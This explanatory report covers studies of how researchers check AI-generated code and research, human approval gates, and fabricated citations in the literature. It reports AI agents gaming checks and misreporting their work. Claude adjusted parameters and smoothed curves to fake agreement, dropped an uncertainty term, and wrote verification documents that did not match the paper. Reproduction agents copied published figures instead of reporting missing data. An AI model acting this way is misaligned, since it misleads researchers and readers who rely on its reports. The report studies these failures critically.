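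Having to correct an error can also discourage people from reporting it, as in the labelling experiment with 2,784 people. In that experiment, described in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared these values themselves to control the errors. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

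The workers who had to supply the right value missed more errors, but their overall accuracy did not fall. Bengio and colleagues do not mention this second result in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that took other factors into account. The extra work also made people less likely to reject correct values, which offset the errors they missed. They may have reported only the errors they were sure of.

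This trade-off could still be harmful in research, because publishing a wrong figure could mislead readers for years, while questioning a correct one might waste an hour.

Whether workers caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the extra work. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for valid figures. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may already have been trying hard, or that the bonus was too small. Workers who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors than sceptical workers did.

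### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

An error message saves the user from having to look for the problem, and it might also remind them to check the next piece of work. Dissanayake and colleagues found some sign of this second effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. The failure may have made participants more alert, and a single success may have been enough to end that alertness.

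The sample is too small to establish this, since the 11 cases came from six people. The drop is also larger than fading alertness would explain. Participants resolved 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if the effect had only worn off, the rate should have been close to that. The correct task may have reassured them, or these six people may have been worse at finding the defects they faced.

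The published counts also disagree by one case. The overall rate of 40% for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14 resolved cases, but the two sequences add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, its result becomes 2 of 11, and the difference is no longer significant in a simple exact test (*p* ≈ 0.14). With the two sequences combined, the rate barely improved after a visible failure, from 38.9% to 40%.

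Larger experiments give little reason to expect a lasting effect on checking. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers whose first three values were wrong checked later values no better than workers whose first three were correct. However, the workers given wrong values had to notice the errors themselves, whereas the programming checks flagged errors automatically.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool in tasks that paid 50 cents for success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, so seeing more errors made people somewhat less willing to rely on the tool. The experiment did not test whether seeing more errors made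 them better at finding the tool's mistakes.

### Does spending longer help?

Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference does not by itself show that another five minutes of checking would have caught many of the missed defects.

But participants who notice the defect also have to diagnose it, change the code and test it again. If this work takes five minutes, it could account for the whole gap, even if everyone spent equally long looking for errors. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how long participants searched before they noticed the defect or gave up.

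The differences between tasks also count against a simple rule that more time means better checking:

| Task | Defects resolved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes |
| Waiting list | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes |
| Tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes |
| Equipment | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes |
| Attendance | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes |
| Class conflicts | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants resolved the billing defect most often, although they spent the least time on that task. Only one of 12 participants resolved the defect in the class-conflicts task, where the agent's code wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The other 11 spent longer on average than the 5.8 minutes typical of a miss, unless the one who succeeded took more than 40 minutes. They apparently had enough time but did not think to test two back-to-back classes.

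Time probably still matters somewhat. Participants spent a larger share of their time without typing when they resolved a defect than when they missed it (62% compared with 43%), which could mean they were reading or thinking. In the study by Beck and colleagues, time had almost no direct correlation with accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, slower workers missed fewer errors but rejected more correct values.

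### How scientists check code from an AI system

These experiments used short tasks with planted errors. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, asked 868 researchers who write code, nearly all in the United States, about their normal work. Among AI users, those who accepted more lines of generated code at a time felt more productive (a correlation of 0.31). So did less experienced programmers and those who made less use of practices such as testing and code review.

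This could mean that some scientists judge their productivity by how much code they get and overlook whether it works. But the survey did not measure code quality, and the number of lines accepted explained only about a tenth of the variation in perceived productivity. Beginners may actually gain the most from AI help. Some scientists also accept a long draft because they intend to rewrite it.

The same survey asked AI users to describe one recent task and how they had decided that the result was acceptable. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 usable answers. Many respondents mentioned more than one check:

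| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |

People don't always write down everything they did, so the true shares may be higher. A quick check can also be enough, as when a scientist asks for blue bars in a chart and can see whether they are blue. But running the code shows little about whether it merged two datasets correctly. Running the code was the only check in 31 of 88 accounts of debugging. In debugging, an error message may disappear because the AI system fixed the problem or merely because the code no longer reports it.

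Scientists' confidence in their own evaluation was not detectably related to which checks they described or how many. It was higher among those who were more confident in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) or in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Scientists may be partly trusting the tool instead of checking its work, although the short written answers could also hide a real link between checking and confidence.

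O'Brien and colleagues think it is more important for a check to bring in evidence from outside the exchange between the user and the AI system than for it to be formal. A hand calculation, an older program that does the same job or a colleague's review can provide such evidence, whereas running the code or asking the same system to explain it stays inside the exchange. In the billing task, a participant who knew that a charge and an equal refund must add up to zero had an answer that did not depend on the agent.

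The survey took place in the summer of 2025, when most respondents were not yet using agents that run code, fix errors and write their own tests. As agents do more of this work, scientists may spend less time designing checks and more time judging whether the agent's checks suit the task.

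## What happens when a whole research project is delegated?

An error in a short coding task usually stays in that task, but an error from the first week of a whole project can affect every later calculation, even as the draft looks better to the researcher each day. Several researchers who handed over whole projects have described what went wrong. Economists have also run the same AI model 280 times under different amounts of human control, which gives a better idea of how often such projects fail.

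### A physics paper in two weeks

In late December 2025 Schwartz, the Harvard physicist, tried to produce a paper by giving written instructions to Claude Code, which ran the model Claude Opus 4.5. His own rules barred him from editing the files or pasting in his own calculations. The paper concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. Schwartz wanted a correct prediction at a point in this number's distribution where the usual approximations fail. He chose the problem because it resembled a second-year doctoral project and he was confident he could solve it himself.

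Claude worked from a plan of 102 tasks. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 of them and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of finding the errors behind the mismatch.

Claude corrected most of these mistakes once Schwartz pointed them out. After a couple more days, he asked it to look for errors and it found no more. Yet the paper's central formula was still wrong, and the next plot turned out to be partly invented. The plot was supposed to show the prediction's uncertainty from three sources, but Claude left one out because it decided that source made the uncertainty too large. It then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

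The central formula was a factorization formula, which splits a prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the problem immediately. Confirming the problem took him hours, although the instruction that fixed it was two sentences long.

Schwartz describes two habits that made asking Claude to find errors a weak check. Claude tended to stop looking after finding one error, so he had to repeat the request until nothing new came up. But if he pressed for long enough, Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want. A reply of "no errors" therefore didn't show that the work was correct. Claude also wrote documents that supposedly verified its formulas but contained coefficients that were not in the paper.

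Other checks worked better:

| Check | What it exposed |
|---|---|
| Having Claude compare the draft with its own notes, one file at a time | Formulas that differed from the notes |
| Reading the draft and questioning particular terms | Adjusted parameters, and results stated without a derivation |
| Working out whether the central formula suited this physical system | The wrong factorization formula |
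| Running the field's standard cross-checks | Bugs in the equations or the code, every time |
| Asking GPT and Gemini to check the calculations | More errors, though all three models missed some terms |

The standard cross-checks rely on facts that Claude could not alter. For example, physicists can expand a new formula into a series and compare its first terms with results they already know. They can also check that the prediction does not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that they introduced for convenience. Claude did not think of these tests, but once Schwartz named one, Claude could carry it out in about five minutes.

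Even a good cross-check can't reveal errors if the code is bound to pass it. At one point Claude replaced the paper's formula with a simpler one that automatically gave the right answer in a limiting case, so the agreement in that case was no evidence that the physics was right.

The finished paper went through more than 110 drafts, and Schwartz stands by it. He estimates that the two-week project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or roughly six to eleven times as long. He can only guess at how long the work would have taken, but even half that speedup would be large.

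The case shows that a model could produce a convincing but wrong paper and then fail to find its errors, and that delegating most of the labour can be worthwhile for an expert who checks every step. It is little evidence of how often either happens. Schwartz picked a problem whose answer he could judge, and a researcher without that knowledge might have stopped at the draft from the third day. Opus 4.5 is also about a year old, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

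### Finishing weak ideas because finishing is cheap

Gans spent 2025 working through a list of old ideas for economics papers, using AI from the start of each project to work quickly. Once satisfied with a paper, Gans released it and sent it to a journal without first discussing it with colleagues.

Gans carefully checked the mathematics, so this was not uncritical delegation. But some papers' claims about equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour, turned out to be incomplete. Gans used to keep models simple and move back and forth between the formal argument and an intuitive explanation. AI made it easy to write more general and complicated models, and that method no longer worked for them.

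Referees caught the problems. It was rare for more than one referee to notice, Gans writes, but "thankfully, there was always one". Gans could only know about the errors that somebody found, however. Suppose that each paper has three referees, and each independently has a 20% chance of noticing an error of this kind. Then:

- two or more notice it in about 10% of cases
- exactly one notices it in about 38%
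- nobody notices it in about 51%

If two referees rarely notice the same error, there are probably some errors that no referee noticed. This wouldn't follow if journals usually chose one specialist who reliably spots such errors. The 20% figure is invented.

Gans also finished papers that were hardly worth writing. When a project becomes difficult, researchers normally ask whether the idea is worth the effort, and they drop some of the weaker ideas. With AI, the work seldom became difficult enough for Gans to ask this. Gans completed papers about waiting at an airport and leaving a theatre, and learned only from referees that the ideas were minor. Other weak ideas became extra sections in better papers.

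A paper can be correct and still not be worth anyone's time, so checking the output more carefully would not have solved this problem. Finishing such a paper may even make sense for the author if it takes only a few days, but referees and readers still have to spend time on it.

Gans says the attempt to do research at high speed without much human input failed, but still credits AI with making the year's research better. For 2026, Gans planned to keep using AI, with more seminars, and to wait at least a month before releasing anything. It is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from AI, because Gans was also deliberately rushing, had cut out colleagues' comments, and admits to not having been great at filtering ideas before.

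### An error a colleague noticed in ten minutes

The astrophysicist Paul Sutter had developed an algorithm that finds voids, the large empty regions between galaxies. In February 2026 he presented a new version to a room of collaborators. Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, reports that Sutter had written it with extensive help from AI. The new version was ten times faster than the old one and could handle surveys a hundred times larger.

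Ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator said something seemed off. The new code mishandled the edges of the survey, and every later result depended on that step. Such programs can easily go wrong there, because the survey records no galaxies beyond its edges and the missing data can look like empty space.

Sutter's description of the episode sounds more like an ordinary flaw in a method, of a kind people also introduce without AI, than like AI hallucination, which is how Tangermann treats it. The case is still a warning against relying on expertise to catch such flaws, because Sutter missed this one while working on his own algorithm in his own field. Not having spent weeks with the code may have given his collaborator an advantage. A good test would have been to run both versions on the same survey and examine any voids near the edge that only one version found.

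Schwartz, Gans and Sutter all learned that something was wrong and chose to write about it. Researchers who never found their errors can't report them, and those whose projects went smoothly have less reason to publish an account. The three researchers' accounts help show how delegation fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Two hundred projects with and without human decisions

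Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, measured failure rates in a later version of HLER, the system that turns a dataset into a draft paper. They ran it 100 times with two kinds of control and 100 times without them. Both sets of runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and identical prompts for the agents that did the reasoning.

In the controlled arm, R code that the language model could not change prepared the data and estimated the results. A researcher also had to approve the project at three decision gates: the choice of question, the strategy for identifying cause and effect, and the decision to publish. The earlier version lacked the second gate. In the other arm, the model wrote its own code for the data and the estimates, and each stage led automatically to the next.

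Three experts with doctoral-level training in economics or quantitative social science judged every run by majority vote. They assessed whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the text matched the results.

| | No gates or fixed code | Gates and fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Question was feasible | 37% | 83% |
| Causal identification was credible | 31% | 65% |
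| Text and results were consistent | 29% | 78% |
| Critical failure | 72% | 16% |

The experts also classified each failed run by its most serious problem. Fabricated references and other invented content accounted for 21 failures without the controls and 3 with them. Text that misreported the results accounted for 18 without the controls and 3 with them.

The runs used four datasets. The largest gap was for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that human control would help most with data that rarely appeared in the model's training, and a search of medical literature found only two mentions of this dataset. The other three datasets don't follow the prediction consistently. UK Biobank, with over 18,000 mentions, had a larger gap than a Chinese retirement survey with about 5,000.

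### When stopping a project counts as a success

In one run, the proposed study would test whether a rural health insurance scheme in China reduced inflammation, by comparing rural residents with urban ones before and after the scheme began. The fixed code's test showed that the two groups had not followed similar paths beforehand, so the parallel trends assumption was not credible. Early drafts still played down the problem and suggested that a smaller sample might solve it. The AI reviewers took several rounds to treat it as a reason not to publish, and the researcher refused to approve the paper at the last gate.

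Zhu and colleagues counted this run as a success because their coding rule treats a run as a failure only if a flawed study goes forward, and the gates are meant to stop flawed studies. The rule is reasonable, but it means the 16% is not the share of controlled runs that produced flawed work.

They do not report how many runs the researchers stopped, though the other results imply a minimum. In the controlled arm, 35 of the 100 runs failed on identification, but only 16 counted as critical failures. Even if all 16 were among those 35, at least 19 flawed runs must have ended at a gate. This gives a different comparison:

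| Out of 100 runs in each arm | No gates or fixed code | Gates and fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one critical flaw | 72 | At least 35 |
| Studies that went forward | 100 | At most 81 |
| Flawed studies that went forward | 72 | 16 |
| Flawed share of the studies that went forward | 72% | At least 19.8% |

The controls reduced failures by 56 percentage points. At least 19 of those points came from refusing flawed studies, and at most 37 from producing fewer of them. Refusing a flawed study helps readers, but it still leaves the researcher without a paper.

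Refusing projects can also make a system look better than it is. A gatekeeper who rejected every project would have a failure rate of zero but publish nothing. Ruling out a milder version of this problem would require knowing how many sound studies the gatekeepers stopped. Only 65 controlled runs had credible identification, so at most 65 could have led to a sound published study, compared with 28 without the controls. The controlled system could therefore have produced more than twice as many good papers, but how many it did produce depends on the refusals, which were not reported.

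The rule creates a smaller problem for the judging. The experts were not told which arm a run belonged to, but only the controlled arm could produce a record that ended in a refusal, so they could probably have recognised those runs.

### Separating the gates from the fixed code

Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 projects on two of the datasets to test each control separately. Every combination had 20 runs:

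| | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed code | 4 failures (20%) | 7 failures (35%) |
| Without fixed code | 9 failures (45%) | 14 failures (70%) |

Fixed code halved the failure rate in the right-hand column, where nobody could refuse a project, so at least this part of the gain did not come from stopping flawed studies.

The groups are small, but combining the rows and columns helps somewhat. There were 11 failures in 40 runs with fixed code and 23 in 40 without it, a difference that chance would seldom produce (*p* ≈ 0.01). There were 13 failures in 40 runs with gates and 21 in 40 without them, which could more easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.11), so the evidence for the gates on their own is weaker than the headline result suggests.

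In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, each control seems to have partly made up for the absence of the other. Adding gates reduced failures by 25 points when the model wrote its own code, but by only 15 points when the code was fixed. Zhu and colleagues instead see tentative signs that the two controls strengthen each other, because removing both raised failures by 50 points, while removing each alone raised them by 15 and 25 points, or 40 in total. But that gap is evidence for the opposite conclusion. The 10-point difference is two runs out of 20, so the experiment can't settle the question.

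It is also unclear why fixed code helped so much. In the main experiment, errors in processing data or running code were the most serious problem in only one run per arm. The model's own code may have caused errors that the experts recorded under another heading, such as a coefficient in the text that did not match the regression. Fixed code may also have kept the model from trying designs that the data could not support.

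Zhu and colleagues did not observe how long the gatekeepers spent at each gate or what they examined, and did not test whether another researcher would have made the same decisions. A researcher in a hurry might approve a project after a glance, and the gate would then add little beyond a record of the approval. The result therefore applies to gates staffed by people who were willing to refuse and who knew they were taking part in a study of oversight. The experiment did not address how to set up gates that people take seriously.

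### Teams that checked published research

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower task than writing a paper. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results, find coding errors and propose further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight.

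Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, and AI-assisted teams reproduced about the same share, 91%. AI-led teams reproduced only 37%, took longer, and found fewer errors of every kind.

The assisted teams, which kept people in charge, did nearly as well as the teams without AI on most measures but found significantly fewer major coding errors. An earlier version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), reports that they still found 0.4 more of these errors per team than the AI-led teams, so human involvement evidently helped.

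These results are now mainly of historical interest. The earlier version dates from January 2025, before the coding agents researchers use today, and Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, note that the AI-led teams had particular trouble with code that mishandled the data because of conceptual errors.

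### Agents that reproduce published results

By June 2026, agents could do much of this work alone. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 specific results. Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right, and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. In 2024, the best agent on a similar test had scored 19% on the test's hardest level.

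Claude Code fully reproduced 78.0% of the papers and Codex 35.8%, where a paper counted only if the agent got every result from it right. These scores are lower than those for individual results because each additional result is another chance to make an error, which is a general difficulty with long projects. The papers had about four results each. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent that is right 93.4% of the time has about a 76% chance of getting four results in a row right (0.934⁴) and about a 26% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

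These scores can't be compared directly with the 37% for AI-led teams. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that had come out identically in three manual runs, so the agents never had to deal with code that failed to reproduce the paper. The agents did have to fix missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the original author's computer, which Claude Code managed every time.

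In the impossible tasks, necessary data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report that. Claude Code and Codex both did so every time when they had only the replication files. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents sometimes copied the expected figure from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing.

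Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to try defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to those in the paper. With these new instructions, accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. Claude Code had done slightly worse with the paper alone, so the new wording does not seem to have caused its errors. The wording apparently mattered a good deal for Codex, but both conclusions rest on only ten tasks, each repeated three times.

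This weakness matters for anyone who uses an agent to check a finding, because an agent with access to the published answer can reach it without testing the finding. Kubota and colleagues' automated system carries a related risk. It writes code from a paper's description, scores how closely the output matches the published table, and revises the code until the score reaches 95 out of 100. If the published table contains a mistake, the system may keep changing correct code until it reproduces the mistake. The system also reports the discrepancies it finds, which gives a person a chance to notice the mistake.

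Reproducing a result also skips most of the work in a research project. The agents received a question, a design and working code from other people. If the original study had relied on a false parallel trends assumption, a perfect reproduction would have returned the same misleading estimate.

### Do better models make human checking less valuable?

Zhu and colleagues argue that reliability depends on how researchers organise the work as well as on the model. Their experiment supports this because it used the same model in both arms, but that also means it can't show how much a better model would have achieved without gates. Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and the 72% failure rate would probably be lower with a current one.

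The earlier formula for the cost of delegating can be rearranged to show when a check is still worth making:

net benefit of a check = *p* × *d* × *L* − *c*

Suppose a gate takes ten hours of a researcher's time (*c*) and finds half of the serious errors (*d*), and each missed error wastes 500 hours (*L*). The gate saves time on average if the error rate (*p*) is above 4%, meaning that more than 4% of projects contain such an error (10 ÷ (0.5 × 500)). At a rate of 72%, it would save an average of 170 hours per project. If a better model brought the rate below 4%, this gate would take more time than it saved.

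But as models improve, *d* may fall along with *p* if the remaining errors resemble Schwartz's factorization formula, which looked natural even to a specialist. With *d* at 0.2, the same check is no longer worthwhile once the error rate is below 10%. The researcher would then be right to drop it, even though nearly one project in ten might still be seriously wrong.

Better models can also make checking faster. Schwartz had to choose the cross-checks, but Claude could run each one in minutes, whereas he thinks a student might have needed two weeks. If AI help reduced the ten hours of checking to one, the gate would still be worthwhile at an error rate as low as 0.4%.

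Zhu and colleagues' mathematical model deals with a related choice, how to divide a fixed amount of attention between a gate at one step and general supervision of the project. In simplified notation, the best share for the gate is:

share = (1 / *g*) × ln(*k* × *n* × *g* / *s*)

Here *n* is the number of options the AI system generates at that step, *k* measures how closely they cluster in quality, and *g* and *s* measure how productive attention is at the gate and in general supervision. If *k* × *n* × *g* is no greater than *s*, the researcher should not have a gate there. The general quality of the AI system's output is not in the formula, so a better system with the same *k* would not change the best division of attention. The model fixes the total amount of attention from the start, so it can't show whether researchers could safely supervise less overall. Zhu and colleagues did not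 measure these quantities in their experiment.

Gans expects human judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing to remain important even if language models improve greatly. Schwartz also thinks current models lack this judgement, but expected them to reach the level of a new PhD or a postdoctoral researcher by about March 2027. Neither forecast is a strong reason to keep or drop a particular check. A researcher can get better evidence by recording how often the check finds a serious error in their own projects.

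Having a strong model do the checking does not necessarily reduce the work for people. In November 2026 a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) objects that many of these were the AI system's own mistakes. The project screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism and found very little. The 872 claims came from a detailed examination of 659 papers.

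Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few claims about papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a study's statement that its simulations matched observations of galaxies. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Claude's proposed correction gave too much weight to a single calibration method. Specialists avoid relying on any one method because each is known to be uncertain.

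Torrey examined too few claims to establish how many of the 872 are wrong, and some may be real errors that deserve correction. Specialists would have to go through the list to find out. Even at half an hour per claim, that would take 436 hours, or about eleven working weeks.

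## How much unchecked AI output reaches the published literature?

Researchers have looked for unchecked work in the published literature by counting fabricated references, which are easier to see than untested analyses. Accounts of single projects can't show how often unchecked work gets published, and readers can't tell from a paper whether its authors tested an agent's analysis. But if a paper cites a work that doesn't exist, nobody can have read that work, so at least that citation went unchecked.

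### What a fabricated reference can and can't show

In early 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited one of his publications. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that the cited title resembled a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021, but the citation named *Nature* as the journal and gave an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said that ChatGPT had helped identify references and that the team had independently verified all of them. The author described this one as a corrupted citation that had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected it in March.

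A bad reference therefore proves little about the rest of a paper. Its authors may have read the right work and then had a language model reformat the reference list, which can change titles and identifiers. People and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers) also invent references without AI.

A paper with no fabricated references can still be full of unchecked AI output. Its citations may be real but not support its claims, which Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers a bigger and more important problem than fabrication. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that such tools almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They still cite papers for claims those papers do not support.

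Suppose an author accepts *n* references from an AI system without checking any, and each has a chance *h* of being invented. Then:

chance that the paper contains a fabricated reference = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews, and nearly 20% of their 176 references were fabricated. At that rate, 89% of papers with ten unchecked AI-generated references would contain at least one fabricated reference. If the tool fabricated only one reference in 1,000, the share would drop to 1%, even though the authors would be just as careless. A decline in fabricated references may therefore reflect better tools rather than more checking.

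### Three attempts to count them

The best-known count comes from a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, examined about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published since January 2023. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication. According to ThePrint, they verified 97.1 million references against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and identified 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose quickly:

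| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). This is worrying because people read reviews to find out what the literature contains.

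Naddaf and Quill reported a smaller count by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The sample was just over 4,000 publications from 2025, spread evenly across five large publishers. The software ranked them by how many serious citation errors they contained and how typical those errors were of AI. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand and found that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the same rate (65 in about 4,000) held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. *Nature*'s more cautious headline claim was that at least tens of thousands were affected.

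The largest estimate comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. They estimate that these collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Their data ended in August, so the figure assumes the trend continued for the rest of the year.

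### Why the figures differ so much

These totals count different things. *Nature*'s 110,000 is a number of publications, while the other two are numbers of references. To compare them, it helps to look at the share of papers affected:

| | Topaz and colleagues | *Nature* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Open-access biomedical papers | Five large publishers, all subjects | Three preprint servers and PubMed Central |
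| What they counted | References with a PubMed identifier but no matching title | References that people could not find | Unmatched references above the level before language models |
| Papers affected | 0.2% in 2025 | 1.6% in 2025 | Up by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection |

The remaining differences come largely from how each team handled false matches. A real reference can look fabricated if it contains a misspelling or an abbreviated title, or if it comes from a regional journal that the databases do not cover.

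Topaz and colleagues used AI to separate such cases from real fabrications, and validated the method on 500 records. According to Practical Neurology, the validation estimated the share of flagged references that are fabricated (precision), but not the share of fabricated references that the system flags (recall). Most of the 4,046 cases are therefore probably real fabrications, but nobody knows how many the system missed.

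The audit may have missed most of the invented references. Its system examined only references that carried a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the total. An invented paper has no identifier of its own. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that the fakes in the count acquired one when a publisher's software wrongly matched them to real papers. If so, the audit would usually have missed a fake that resembled no real paper. The same reader described a 2025 materials science paper, outside the scope of the audit, with at least nine apparently invented references, including one to a work by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

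*Nature* relied on people for the final decision. Of the 100 publications that the software ranked as most suspicious, 22 turned out to cite genuine works and 13 remained unclear, so the ranking alone would have been a poor basis for accusing anyone. The journalists did not check several hundred other publications that carried some risk, so 1.6% is probably an underestimate for the sample. With 65 cases, chance alone could also put the figure anywhere between about 1.2% and 2.0%.

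Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated. They looked up every title in two large databases, used a language model to remove items such as news articles, repaired badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for whatever was left. Some references still had no match, as some always had before language models. They subtracted this earlier level:

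estimated hallucinations = unmatched references now − unmatched references expected from the years before language models

The subtraction removes ordinary errors only if their rate would have stayed the same. That is plausible, since the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. But if authors have since cited more works that the databases miss, the method counts the extra mismatches as hallucinations. In PubMed Central the estimated excess was 0.27% of references in August 2025, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points in ordinary mismatches would account for over a third of it.

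The method can also undercount invented references. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. Once a few authors have copied the same invented reference, it passes this test.

Both large audits covered PubMed Central, so their results are roughly comparable. Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is about one reference in 370. Topaz and colleagues' figures for 2025 imply about one in 12,500, assuming that affected papers that year had the audit's average number of fakes and that all papers had its average number of checked references. The first rate is more than thirty times the second, a gap far too large for the choice of papers to explain.

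The evidence that the rate is rising is much stronger than the evidence for the rate itself. Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, well after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Topaz and colleagues have no figures from before ChatGPT, but even if human error and fraud without AI caused every case in 2023 and continued at the same rate, they would account for only about a tenth of the rate in early 2026. Paper mills may have grown since 2023, though, and may use language models themselves.

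*Nature*'s hand-checked figure of 1.6% is the easiest to defend as a minimum for the share of publications with at least one fabricated reference. The share containing unchecked AI output could be far higher. If unchecked AI use accounts for all of the 1.6%, and leaves a fabricated reference in half the publications where it occurs, about 3% of publications would contain unchecked output. If it leaves one in only a tenth of them, the share would be 16%. No one has measured this rate, and the calculation leaves out papers whose authors checked the references but not the analysis.

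### Did peer review remove them?

Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. They found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained, so editors and referees seem to have removed few of them.

The true share may be somewhat lower because some unmatched references are real works that the databases missed, and referees had no reason to object to those. If a third of the unmatched references were real and all of them stayed in, about 78% of the fabricated ones did too.

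However, this comparison includes only preprints that journals went on to publish. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive said its software flagged about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers. Journals may therefore stop many fabricated references by rejecting whole manuscripts, but seldom remove them from the papers they accept. Authors can send a rejected manuscript elsewhere, so some of these references may still get published.

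Preprint servers apply lighter checks. arXiv's moderators judge whether a submission is suitable but do not peer-review it or systematically audit its references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations still passed moderation.

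Publishers rarely act after publication. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, 98.4% of the papers they had flagged were still uncorrected. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because authors might then check more carefully. Topaz would retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and gives the example of a paper in which 18 of 30 references appear to be fabricated. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks correction is more proportionate when these are incidental.

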